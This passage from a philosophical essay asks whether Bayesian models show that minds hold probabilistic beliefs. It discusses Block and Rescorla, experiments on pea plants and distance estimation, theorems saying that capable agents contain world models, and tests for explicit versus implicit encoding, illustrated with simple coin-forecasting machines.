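Their argument is also limited in scope. As they note, ordinary probabilities are a special case of some of the rival theories. If the mind turned out to use ranges of probabilities, the standard Bayesian model would be wrong in detail, but the mind would still have inner states that measure uncertainty. Ned Block's objection is more radical, because he questions whether such states need exist at all.

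### Pea plants that seem to weigh risks

In a 2023 passage that Rescorla quotes, Block argued that evolution is a "pro-instrumentalist mechanism". Natural selection should favour behaving like a Bayesian because it is useful, but selection acts on what an organism does. Any internal process that produced the right behaviour would be enough, whether or not it involved probabilities.

His example is an experiment on peas. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, divided the roots of each plant between two pots. Both pots supplied the same average level of nutrients, but the level was constant in one and fluctuated in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. This agrees with a theory that biologists developed for foraging animals, which says that an animal has reason to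 gamble only if it would starve on the average ration. The plants therefore behaved as if they took account of both the mean and the variance, although they have no nervous system.

Dener and colleagues add that the non-linear effects of nitrogen on growth may explain part of the result, without any evolved mechanism for coping with variance. An invented growth curve shows how this could work. Suppose that nutrient levels of 0, 1 and 2 produce 0, 1 and 4 units of root, and that levels of 8, 9 and 10 produce 20, 23 and 24. In poor soil, alternating between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2 units, while a constant 1 produces 1. In rich soil, alternating between 8 and 10 produces an average of 22, while a constant 9 produces 23. The plant's preference switches as the theory predicts because the curve gets steeper at low levels and flatter at high ones, even though nothing in the plant tracks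 the variance.

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, draws the same lesson for the human brain. Van Bergen and colleagues had scanned people's brains while they looked at tilted gratings and turned a bar to match each one. From activity in the visual cortex, they estimated both the tilt and a measure of uncertainty about it. When this measure was high, people's answers were less precise and more biased away from the horizontal and vertical. Van Bergen and colleagues concluded that the visual system monitors its own uncertainty. Block replies that neurons tuned to different tilts compete, and that the measure could equally describe how close the competition is. A competition can have a probable winner without anything in it representing that probability, as in a wrestling match where one wrestler is stronger.

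Rescorla agrees that the plants have no degrees of belief, but thinks the case has little bearing on perception. A plant can respond to objective chances without degrees of belief, as can a machine built to track how often a coin lands heads. Nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for the pea plant, or shown that a Bayesian model would explain several findings about its roots at once. We have no reason to add beliefs to the physical explanation of the plant, just as we have none in the case of the lectern that supposedly believes it is in the best place in the world. The navigation model does add something, because no available alternative explains as much. Rescorla also sees no reason why evolution would favor simulated inference over real inference.

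Rescorla never inferred credal states merely from behaviour that fits expected utility theory, so the experiment does not undermine his argument from explanation. But it makes the instrumentalist's alternative more credible than a mere possibility, because it shows how an ordinary physical response can resemble a decision about risk.

Block and Rescorla disagree less about the brain scans than their labels suggest. Block allows that the degree of competition could count as an implicit representation of uncertainty. He objects to explicit representations, in which the visual system assigns, say, a probability of 0.7 to redness at a certain place. Rescorla's realism requires only implicit encoding, so Block's argument against explicit representations does not refute it. They still disagree about whether the evidence for implicit encoding is good.

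### When the statistics change

Rescorla's second argument is based on the fact that people's estimates shift, often quickly, when the statistics of their surroundings shift. After seeing scenes lit from an unusual direction, for instance, they judge shapes differently. A realist can say that the prior has changed to match the new conditions. Rescorla argues that an instrumentalist has no principled explanation, because if a system merely simulates inference with one prior, there is no reason to expect it to move to the outputs appropriate to another.

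In 2011 Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer published an experiment that isolates this effect well. People travelled a distance in a virtual world and then tried to reproduce it. The distances in each session came from a short, medium or long range, and the ranges overlapped. Petzschner (2012) reports in *Magnitude estimation in humans* that people overestimated the short distances within each range and underestimated the long ones, so their answers shifted towards the middle. They therefore reproduced the same distance differently depending on the range used in that session.

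Petzschner and Glasauer explained this with a model that updates its prior after every trial. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.7 to the current measurement and 0.3 to the prior's mean. A measurement of 10 metres gives an estimate of 9.1 in a session where the average distance is 7, and 10.9 in a session where the average is 13. (The real model works with logarithms of distance, because errors grow with the distance travelled.)

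Participants received feedback on their accuracy only in a few practice trials. This matters because reward can train a system to imitate a Bayesian, as it did with the network that Weisswange and colleagues taught to combine sight and sound. Changing the rewards could also train such a network to imitate a Bayesian with a new prior. But the participants' answers in the distance experiment shifted without any reward to learn from.

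Block finds Rescorla's argument unconvincing because whatever allows a system to simulate the effect of a prior might also allow it to simulate the effect of a change in the prior. Rescorla replies that this is only a possibility. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, so defeating it requires another explanation that is at least as good.

A simple system could store a typical distance, move it a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, and always answer with 0.7 times the measurement plus 0.3 times the stored value. It would need no feedback, and its answers would drift towards the middle of whatever range of distances it was given. *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* also addresses these effects with a model whose reference adapts. So Block is right that a simple mechanism can change its outputs in roughly the way a changed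 prior would.

A realist may say that the stored distance counts as a prior, since a Bayesian who thinks that the typical distance drifts over time will also settle into correcting its mean by a fixed fraction. But a prior has a spread as well as a mean. A Bayesian would come to rely more on the prior if the distances in a session varied less around the same average, or if the cues to distance became noisier. The simple system would keep its weights at 0.7 and 0.3 in both cases. People's responses to degraded flow in the navigation study suggest that they do adjust such weights, at least in that task.

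An instrumentalist could give the system a second stored number for the spread of past distances and a third for the noise in the cues, and let these set the weights. The system would then match the Bayesian across all these changes, but it would also contain the quantities the realist said were there and use them as the realist said it did. Little would distinguish simulating inference from performing it. A huge table of answers for every condition would avoid this result, but someone or something would have had to prepare it for conditions the person had never met. Block's reply therefore works against the simplest form of the argument, where only the average shifts, but it becomes less persuasive as a system correctly handles more kinds of change.

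The original model does not fit the distance data perfectly. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* reanalysed the data, with 540 trials per person, and found that people's answers depended on the preceding trial in a way that neither a fixed prior nor Petzschner and Glasauer's updated prior could capture. It explains this dependence by people's beliefs about how continuous the sequence is. This explanation is still broadly Bayesian but uses different hypotheses, so the shift in people's answers did not show which prior they had.

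Shifts in people's answers can also come from how they report what they perceive, rather than from a prior. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* describes an experiment in which people judged their direction of travel without feedback. Their estimates expanded or contracted with the range of available responses, even though the range of directions stayed the same. The study attributes most of this bias to how people mapped what they perceived onto the responses. The distance experiment is less open to this explanation, since people answered by travelling, but the result shows why researchers have to separate what people perceive from how they report it.

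In *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience*, a follow-up to the distance experiment, some participants read the word "short" or "long" before each trial, while others travelled the same distances in the same order without this cue. The words changed people's estimates, so a single running average cannot fully explain them. The instrumentalist can account for this, but again only by adding structure that resembles the realist's. Two running averages, one for each word, might do better, and one of the study's two Bayesian models similarly treats the words as marking separate categories.

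### Realism, mechanisms and black boxes

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that the distinction between realism and instrumentalism is separate from the distinction between models of mechanisms and "black-box" models, which relate inputs to outputs and ignore what comes between. The two are easy to conflate, but knowing whether a model covers the mechanism tells us only what the model is about, not whether to believe its account of that subject.

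| Type of model | Realist attitude | Instrumentalist attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The optimal solution to a task truly explains why people respond as they do | The formula is a handy way to predict responses |
| Mechanistic | The brain has states and steps like those in the model | A model of neural circuits is a handy way to predict responses, whether or not the brain has such circuits |

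Biologists accept some explanations that leave out the mechanism. Some cicadas emerge after a prime number of years, and one explanation is that a prime cycle coincides less often with the cycles of other species. This explanation can be true even if it omits how a cicada keeps time. Williams and Drayson think a Bayesian model that specifies only the best response to a task can be explanatory in the same way. They also deny that idealisation commits anyone to instrumentalism, since physicists use frictionless planes in theories they take to be approximately true.

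This correction is useful, but it offers a weaker kind of realism than the one Block and Rescorla disagree about. An optimality explanation could also be true of the pea plants, if their pattern of growth spread because it helped them survive, but that wouldn't mean they had credal states. To find out whether a mind performs inference, we need a realist reading of a mechanistic model, or at least of a model that makes some claim about the states between input and output.

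Researchers do not always make clear which claim they intend. An analysis presented in 2026 used three language models to score 6,941 statements about Bayesian models, drawn from 211 articles in cognitive science. About 76% of the articles leaned towards instrumentalism and 18% towards realism. But roughly two-thirds of the variation in the scores was between statements in the same article, so many articles mixed the two. Articles about perception and movement were more realist than articles about higher cognition, which matches Rescorla's view of where the models do best. The analysis does not establish which position is right, but it shows that a paper that uses the word "inference" may not be making a claim about what happens in the head.

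### Approximate inference

Exact Bayesian calculation is often too slow for any brain, because there are too many hypotheses to consider. Realists therefore usually claim only that the mind approximates it. A common proposal is that the mind draws samples, generating a few possible answers, with more probable ones coming up more often.

Sampling may explain errors that look irrational. If people see a random number before estimating the distance from Los Angeles to San Francisco, their guesses move towards that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Rescorla cites a 2018 model by Lieder and colleagues, in which the random number is the starting point of a chain of samples. Each sample is a small change from the one before, and the chain gradually moves towards more probable answers until the starting point no longer affects it. Suppose the posterior centres on 380 miles, the random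 number is 1,000, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. The chain reaches about 596 after ten steps and about 389 after forty. On this model, people who are hurried or distracted stop sooner and make larger errors, which fits the finding that time pressure and mental load increase anchoring.

Levy argued in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) that even entirely successful Bayesian models cannot show that people reason as Bayes' rule requires. His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In the model, people run a rough physical simulation of the tower, with some randomness to reflect what they cannot see clearly, and base their answer on the results. But Battaglia and colleagues, who proposed the model, suggest that people run only one or a few simulations, whereas a physicist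 would run vastly more.

So few samples can give a very poor estimate. If a tower has a 60% chance of falling, a single simulation gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. The typical error is about 22 percentage points with five simulations and less than 2 with a thousand. Small samples can also produce estimates that violate the laws of probability. Suppose a tower has a 50% chance of falling, and a 40% chance of falling with its red bricks landing in front. Someone who runs five new simulations for each question will rate the second outcome as more probable about a quarter of the time, even though it can't happen without the first. Experiments have found that people make this mistake about towers. Defenders of the model suggest that people simulate only part of the scene, which could make the error systematic rather than random.

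Levy considers the reply that people are at least approximately rational. He thinks a method counts as an approximation if the person using it deliberately gives up accuracy to save effort, or if it comes very close to the right answer. These models usually meet neither condition. Statisticians call the algorithms approximations because they run them long enough to get accurate results, and the name does not apply to a mind that stops after three samples. Another reply is to redefine rationality as making the best use of limited time and effort. Levy objects that this changes the subject from what one should believe to how one should pursue one's goals.

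His argument is a good reason not to treat the success of these models as proof of rationality. It does not rule out that something in the mind is a posterior, and he explicitly leaves the dispute about realism aside. Someone who draws three samples from a process that responds properly to priors and evidence may still be making inferences, only badly. The realist has to show that the process does respond in that way.

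Approximation makes this easier in some ways, but also harder, because a modeller who can choose the algorithm and the number of samples, as well as the prior, can fit many more patterns of behaviour. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, accept that researchers choose among such options rather unsystematically, and that different researchers may explain the same behaviour in conflicting ways.

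It is easier to tell which algorithm people use when they depart from the Bayesian answer, because different approximations can make different mistakes, while all exact methods give the same answers. Zednik and Jäkel describe how Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms for sorting objects into categories with data from human experiments. All three approximate the same Bayesian model, and none of them lists every hypothesis with its probability. The best candidate was a particle filter, which keeps a small set of hypotheses and revises it as each object arrives. Perfect performance could not have separated the three, so people's departures from Bayes may be the most informative evidence about what they are doing.

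## Does success across many tasks force a system to keep something like beliefs?

People's mistakes can help reveal which algorithm they use. Another approach is to ask what every successful system must contain, whatever algorithm it uses. If no system could do well at enough tasks without something like beliefs, we could infer beliefs from competence alone. Some recent theorems support part of this inference, but an older and more famous one supports very little of it.

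### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a successful controller must model what it controls. They thought this would give neuroscience a theoretical basis, since the brain regulates an organism's survival.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system's state varies, a regulator responds to it, and the state and response together determine an outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the same outcome occurs every time. Suppose a regulator sometimes makes one response to a given state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal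 regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all have the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a model because a mapping connects the system's states to the regulator's responses.

But a mapping can send every state to the same response. A shutter that has to keep the light in a room constant in all weathers can simply stay closed. The room is then always dark and the entropy is zero, so no regulator could do better. By this definition the closed shutter is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the same objection and point out that the theorem shows only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy (a rule for choosing actions). The proof also lets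 the response depend directly on the system's current state, so the regulator has nothing to be uncertain about.

### Calculating probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by requiring success at many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, and its depth is the length of the sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

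The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room leads to the next room with probability p, and that the agent must press it ten times, returning to the first room each time it gets through. The agent's first action must commit it to getting through either at most k times or more than k times. If p is 0.3, the chance of getting through at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times, 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the button can set the agent these goals, see where its choice switches, and conclude that p is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but it can't switch far from the right place without exceeding its failure rate.

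Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If p is 0.5, the depth is 51 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. Depth 51 allows only 25 attempts, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening commitment takes one. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. At depth 501, the error is at most 0.1 even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate. The error can be larger relative to p when events are rare. If p is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.021, about twice p.

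The choices of an agent with only immediate goals reveal nothing about any of these probabilities. To reach a state in one step, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. Its choices would be equally good in an environment where every action had the same effects, and where any particular transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training increased from 500 random steps to 10,000, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals up to depth 50. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the proven bound did not apply. But these agents already planned with a model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that an observer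 can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, and doesn't test whether agents trained without a model develop one anyway.

A model of this kind also differs from a posterior. It contains the fixed rules of the environment, whereas a belief state concerns the agent's current situation. An agent that always sees the current state doesn't need a belief state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe the state imperfectly and may act at random. The failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent could choose between the two commitments by tossing a fair coin and achieve half the best possible success without revealing anything. The proof doesn't require beliefs about the current state, though they ought to matter in this setting, because the goals have no deadline.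 After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it has happened to make all the attempts.

As Cifuentes notes, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals refer to the true states. The result would fail if the goals referred to observations instead, because an agent to which every state looked the same could then be optimal without knowing anything about the states. The extension therefore shows that a successful agent's choices must reflect the environment's probabilities, but it gives no reason to think the agent keeps track of where it is.

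### Turning tests into bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with memory directly. In each test, the agent bets on whether a particular event will follow a series of actions. Actions don't affect how a coin lands, so a test with a coin can simply be whether the next flip lands heads, or whether most of the next hundred do.

If the event has probability p given the history so far, the best bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, where the margin m is the distance between p and 1/2. The agent's regret is the fraction of this best chance that it gives up. If it makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

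w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, if the event has probability 0.75 and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75, and its regret is 0.067. Mistakes cost almost nothing when p is close to 1/2, so low regret says little about close calls. But for margins of at least γ, the factor multiplying w is at least

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ),

so an agent with low regret can rarely be wrong about them.

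Now suppose that the agent's memory merges two histories, meaning that it ends up in the same state after both. The agent must then bet in the same way after both. If the event is probable after one history and improbable after the other, any bet that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Randomising doesn't help, because the probabilities of a wrong bet in the two cases always add up to 1. With margins of at least γ, the average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2. If the evaluation draws such a merged pair, together with a test that separates it, with probability q, the overall regret is at least

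q × c(γ)/2.

When γ is 0.25 and q is 0.1, this is about 0.033. An agent with lower regret than that merges such histories less than a tenth of the time.

A machine that remembers only the last flip cannot distinguish eight heads followed by a head from eight tails followed by a head. The counting machine's probability of another head is 0.91 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. If the forgetful machine bets on heads both times, its regret is zero in the first case and 0.78 in the second. Its average regret is therefore 0.39, which is exactly the theorem's minimum for 0.32, the smaller of the two margins.

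Constant policies are less of a problem here than in the good regulator theorem. A machine that always bet on heads could have low regret if heads were nearly always right, so Nayebi requires a mixture of tests in which each answer is clearly right some of the time.

The tests determine which histories a system has to tell apart. Seven heads in ten flips and 67 in a hundred both give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, so a system that bets only on the next flip loses nothing by treating them as the same. It does need to tell them apart if it bets on whether between 60% and 73% of the next thousand flips will land heads. The chance of this is about 0.36 after the shorter run and 0.82 after the longer one, so the right bets are opposite. To do well on both kinds of bet, a system has to keep some information about the spread of the posterior as well as its mean.

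Similarly, a system can discard the pairings in Agarwal and colleagues' bijection task and still give exact forecasts for new inputs. But it would have to keep them if the tests also required it to identify which input had produced a given output.

### Why fair bets hide the probabilities

Even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities behind them. Nayebi proves this with a small example, restated here as a coin with either two heads or two tails. Suppose the probability that it has two heads is 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. Before the first flip, the only possible futures are heads forever and tails forever. An event that would happen only with the two-headed coin has probability 0.6 or 0.9, so the right bet in both worlds is that it will happen. An event that would happen only with the two-tailed coin has probability 0.4 or 0.1, so the right bet is that it won't. Any other event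 is certain or impossible. The best bets are therefore the same in both worlds, and nobody could tell from them which probability applies.

An observer can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent in the first world prefers the event to the six lotteries with chances below 0.6. In the second world, it prefers the event to nine of them. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is the estimate of its probability. If there are K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of such estimates is at most

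2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error (the square root of this bound) is at most 0.05. A regret of 0.01 raises this maximum to 0.15. With only one lottery, whose chance is 1/2, the bound is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, because the choice shows only which side of 1/2 the probability is on.

These bets recover the agent's predictive state, meaning its probabilities for future observations, but not a unique posterior over hidden causes. The strong and weak swapped coins give every sequence of flips the same probability, so an agent reasoning about either pair would make the same choice in every lottery.

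### A network trained only to predict reward

If the tests determine what a system has to remember, a single task may require much less than a full set of beliefs. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, using tasks from earlier experiments on mice. An odour signals a reward, which arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, a tenth of the rewards never arrive. As it waits, the mouse cannot tell whether the reward is still coming or the next interval between trials has begun.

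A Bayesian would keep a posterior over 25 hidden states, each standing for a fifth-of-a-second step in the wait or the interval. The value of a moment is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In this task, it is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities, so a system with the right beliefs can calculate it easily.

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone, without training them to estimate beliefs. The networks' errors in predicting reward were nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs. In networks with 50 units, a linear map from the activity accounted for 67% of the variation in the beliefs, compared with 41% before training. Networks with just two units also learned to predict value, but a linear map recovered the beliefs from their activity much less well. Hennig and colleagues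 concluded that a system can predict value without a belief-like representation, and that only large enough networks had fully belief-like representations.

Despite their low scores, the small networks may have kept most of what a Bayesian would need, in a form that a linear map could not recover. A linear map from two numbers can reach only a plane in a 25-dimensional space, so it could hardly have matched the beliefs closely. But the exact posterior in this task depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward, and on how long ago it happened. Two numbers are therefore enough to determine all 25 probabilities, though not through a linear map.

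The timing of the networks' activity fits this interpretation. Exact beliefs take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. Activity in trained networks of every size showed the same difference, but activity in untrained networks did not reliably show it.

In another task, the size of the reward could change without warning every five trials. The example network that Hennig and colleagues examined settled into one state between trials when rewards were small and another when they were large. A network that used the same state for both would have mispredicted the next reward, so Nayebi's theorem would lead one to expect this sort of distinction.

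Hennig and colleagues suggest that explicit beliefs may be more useful to an animal with several goals in the same environment, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry, because the same beliefs are sufficient for every goal. Nayebi's theorem is a partial converse, because a wider range of tests forces a memory to keep more distinctions. But Hennig and colleagues trained each network on a single task and leave open whether training one on many tasks would make its memory more like a posterior.

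### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in their paper's title to mean only that an outsider who knows the agent's policy can calculate the environment's probabilities from it. They state that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan.

A lookup table could satisfy the requirements of the proof. The simulated environment has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 25 attempts for each goal, a list of about 50,000 opening commitments would cover all the either-or goals. Another 400 entries could give the agent directions from every state to every other. An observer could extract all the probabilities from this table to within the proven error, even though the table never makes a prediction.

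Even so, this result is stronger than the representation theorems. Richens and colleagues point out that those theorems may assign a world model to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own method recovers the environment's true probabilities, and it works only for agents that succeed. It would not work for the lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is, because the lectern would fail nearly every goal.

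The memory theorem is also easy to satisfy without anything that resembles a belief. The record machine never merges two histories, so no set of tests could find a pair that it wrongly treats as the same, yet between forecasts it holds only raw data. A transformer that can look back over its whole input could do the same. The theorem requires a system's memory to differ between histories that call for opposite confident bets, but it doesn't specify how the system stores that difference or uses it to choose a bet.

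Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither keeps any distinction that the tests do not require, then their memories match up to a relabelling of their states. The second condition is necessary because the record machine and the counting machine make identical bets with very different memories.

The theorem is more informative when memory is scarce. Recording 300 flips takes 300 bits, but 16 bits are enough to store the number of heads and the number of flips. Suppose a machine with only 16 bits of memory bet well at every stage of a 300-flip run, on a wide range of tests. It could not be storing the full sequence, so most histories would have to share a memory state with others. To keep its regret low, the machine could merge only histories that called for similar bets, which are roughly those with similar posteriors. Its memory would therefore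 have to track something close to the two counts, although it could still look up every bet in a table.

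## When are probabilities encoded in a system, explicitly or implicitly?

A memory that tracks the two counts need not contain anything that looks like a probability. But Rescorla holds that realists must accept implicit encoding, because no finite system can list a probability for every range of a continuous quantity.

Implicit encoding is easy to claim. If a state can encode probabilities without listing any, we need a way to tell which states do.

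### Parameters and samples

In parametric encoding, a system records a few numbers that determine the whole curve. A Gaussian is determined by its mean and variance, and the coin's Beta curve by the two counts. With a uniform prior, seven heads in ten flips give a probability of 0.27 that the bias lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The counts determine this figure, but the counting machine doesn't store it.

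Groups of neurons could also encode a probability distribution. Rescorla describes a scheme, due to Beck and colleagues, in which each neuron has a preferred value. The mean of the encoded Gaussian is the average of the preferred values, weighted by each neuron's spike count, and the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes. If neurons with preferred values of 40, 50 and 60 fire 2, 6 and 2 spikes, the mean is 50. If they fire 4, 12 and 4, the mean is still 50 but the variance is half as large.

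In sampling encoding, the chance that a system produces a value stands for the probability of that value. For example, suppose a bag holds 132,000 slips of paper, each with a possible bias of a coin towards heads written on it, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After each head, we keep each slip with a chance equal to the bias on it, and after each tail, with a chance of one minus that bias. About a hundred slips should survive seven heads and three tails, and on average 27 of them will show a bias between 0.6 and 0.7. The chance of drawing such a slip is then about 0.27, which matches the posterior probability that the coin's bias is in that range, although that probability isn't written on any slip.

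Sampling can represent curves that no short list of parameters describes. But the system can estimate its probabilities only by drawing values, and a few draws may give a poor estimate. For example, a set of five draws will include no value between 0.6 and 0.7 about one time in five.

Stored numbers do not determine a posterior by themselves. Seven heads in ten flips give a posterior mean of 0.667 with a uniform prior, but 0.6 with a Beta(5, 5) prior. The numbers also do not determine what the posterior is about. Rescorla notes that the same density could describe someone's prior over speeds, sizes or distances. A museum turnstile that has counted ten visitors, seven of them adults, stores the same two numbers as the counting machine, but nobody would say that it has a posterior over a coin's bias.

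### When every state encodes a distribution

Lippl and colleagues warn that too loose a definition of encoding leads to what they call pan-probabilism, where every representation encodes a probability distribution. Suppose a neuron fires at a rate proportional to the speed of an approaching car. The neuron seems to give a single estimate, but an ideal observer who knew how noisy it was, and how fast cars usually go, could use its firing rate to work out a probability for every speed. If that were enough for encoding, the same would be true of any representation, and calling one "probabilistic" would add nothing.

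If a system encoded a posterior whenever an observer could infer one from its state, even a coin lying heads up after its first flip would encode a posterior over its own bias. An observer with a uniform prior would infer that the coin is biased towards heads with probability 0.75, while one with a Beta(5, 5) prior would infer 0.62. The difference comes entirely from the observers. Likewise, a posterior that a probe reads out of a network may come from the outsider who trained the probe, unless the network itself uses what the probe finds.

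The opposite error is to require that a system represent the mathematics of probability, including the rules that define a distribution. Lippl and colleagues object that this requirement would cover people who are explicitly thinking about probability theory but would probably exclude people and animals doing anything else. It would also exclude all four coin machines, because even the grid machine, which rescales its weights after every flip, contains no statement that probabilities should sum to one. Lippl and colleagues think people doubt that probabilistic representations exist partly because these extremes seem to be the only options.

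They prefer the view that a state is probabilistic because of its role in computation. The system's steps must approximate the rules for inferring some aspect of a distribution from observations, or for using that aspect afterwards, but the system need not represent the rules. The coin on the table fails this test because it does nothing with the side that is showing. But a researcher who can freely choose the prior and the likelihood can still make almost any computation fit the rules. Two older debates, about symbols in the mind and about knowledge of language, provide tests that rely less on that choice.

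### How cheaply the system can use the information

In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) attributes what he calls the classical view to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. On this view, a system represents something explicitly if a distinct physical symbol inside it carries that content. The grid machine then has an explicit probability for each bias on its grid, while the counting machine has explicit counts but no explicit probabilities. Supporters of this view do not require every rule to be explicit. A system that needed an explicit rule for applying each of its explicit rules would never get started, so its machinery has to embody some rules. The view fits neural networks less well, because the same connections can store many contents at once without a separate symbol for each.

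Kirsh (1990) argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that explicitness depends on how much computation a system needs to extract the information, not on where the information is located. The numeral "5" represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. Yet someone who had memorised the powers of five could get the answer from either root at once. On this account, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the abilities of the system using the information.

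For the coin machines, the work also depends on which quantity is in question. After seven heads in ten flips, it would be roughly as follows.

| Machine | To forecast the next flip | To find the probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Look up one entry | Work out the flips from the entry's place in the list, count them, add eight terms |
| Record | Count ten flips, do one division | Count ten flips, add eight terms |
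| Counting | Do one division | Add eight terms |
| Grid, with 100 biases | Do 100 multiplications, add the results | Add fifty weights |

The eight terms are the chances of getting each number of heads from zero to seven in eleven flips of a fair coin, and they sum to the required probability. After 667 heads in a thousand flips there would be 668 terms, while the grid machine would still add only fifty weights. None of the machines has a routine for the second task, so the table gives the work each would do if it had one.

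By Kirsh's measure, the table machine is the most explicit of the four about the next flip and the least explicit about whether the coin favours heads. Asking whether a machine's posterior is explicit therefore makes little sense unless we say which of its probabilities we mean. The measure also somewhat weakens pan-probabilism, because it counts only the system's own computation, not what an observer could infer. But it sets no limit on how much computation is too much. The record machine could eventually calculate anything about the posterior from its list of flips, so calling its posterior "very implicit" is hard to distinguish from saying that it only has the data.

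### One cause for many answers

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different test for whether someone tacitly knows a rule or only knows a list of its results. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out and criticises his argument. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* is true if John is bald. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another has 21 axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a fluent speaker's understanding fits both equally well. The table machine and the counting machine present the same problem.

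Evans looked for the difference in what causes the speaker to understand a sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows the shorter theory has twenty internal states, one for each word, and the states for a sentence's two words help cause her to understand it. The state for *a* therefore helps her understand all ten sentences that contain *a*. She might understand *Ga* the first time she hears it, having met *a* and *G* only in other sentences. Or after an injury, she might suddenly understand none of the ten sentences containing *a*. Either pattern could be evidence for such states, because it would be surprising if she had learned 100 separate facts.

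Martin Davies, who developed the idea in 1987, added evidence from revision, which can distinguish theories that are even more similar. For example, one theory might include the rule for combining with names in each predicate's axiom, while another states it once in a separate axiom. A speaker with the separate axiom could change how all her sentences fit together by revising that axiom, but a speaker without it would have to revise ten predicate axioms.

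We can run a similar test on the coin machines by introducing a fault and seeing which forecasts change. There are 2,047 possible histories of up to ten flips.

| Machine | Fault | Histories with a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The entry for one order of seven heads and three tails is wrong | 1 |
| Counting, with a table over counts in place of the fraction | The entry for seven heads in ten flips is wrong | 120 |
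| Counting | The 2 in the fraction becomes a 3 | 2,047 |

The table machine has 120 separate entries for seven heads in ten flips, one for each order, so a fault in one entry leaves the other 119 forecasts at 2/3. The machine with a table over counts passes through the same state for all 120 orders, so a fault there affects all 120 forecasts but not those for other counts. In the counting machine, all the forecasts have a single cause. By Evans's standard, the counting machine has the rule of succession, while the table machine has only a list of the rule's results.

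A fault in the counts themselves, by contrast, would change all the later forecasts together. Seven and three differ by a single digit in binary, so an error in one digit could change the stored number of heads from seven to three. The forecast would then fall from 0.667 to 0.333, and ten more heads would raise it to only 0.636 instead of 0.818. These forecasts would be exactly those of a Bayesian who had seen three heads in the first ten flips.

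This alone doesn't set the counting machine apart. The table machine has to keep its place in the list, and a fault that moved it to the wrong place would also upset its later forecasts until the list ran out. Those forecasts would match the ones made by a Bayesian who had misremembered some flips. The important difference is that the counting machine reaches the same state after any of the 120 orders, whereas the table machine reaches 120 different places. The record machine also stores the orders separately, but it reduces them to the same two numbers whenever it makes a forecast.

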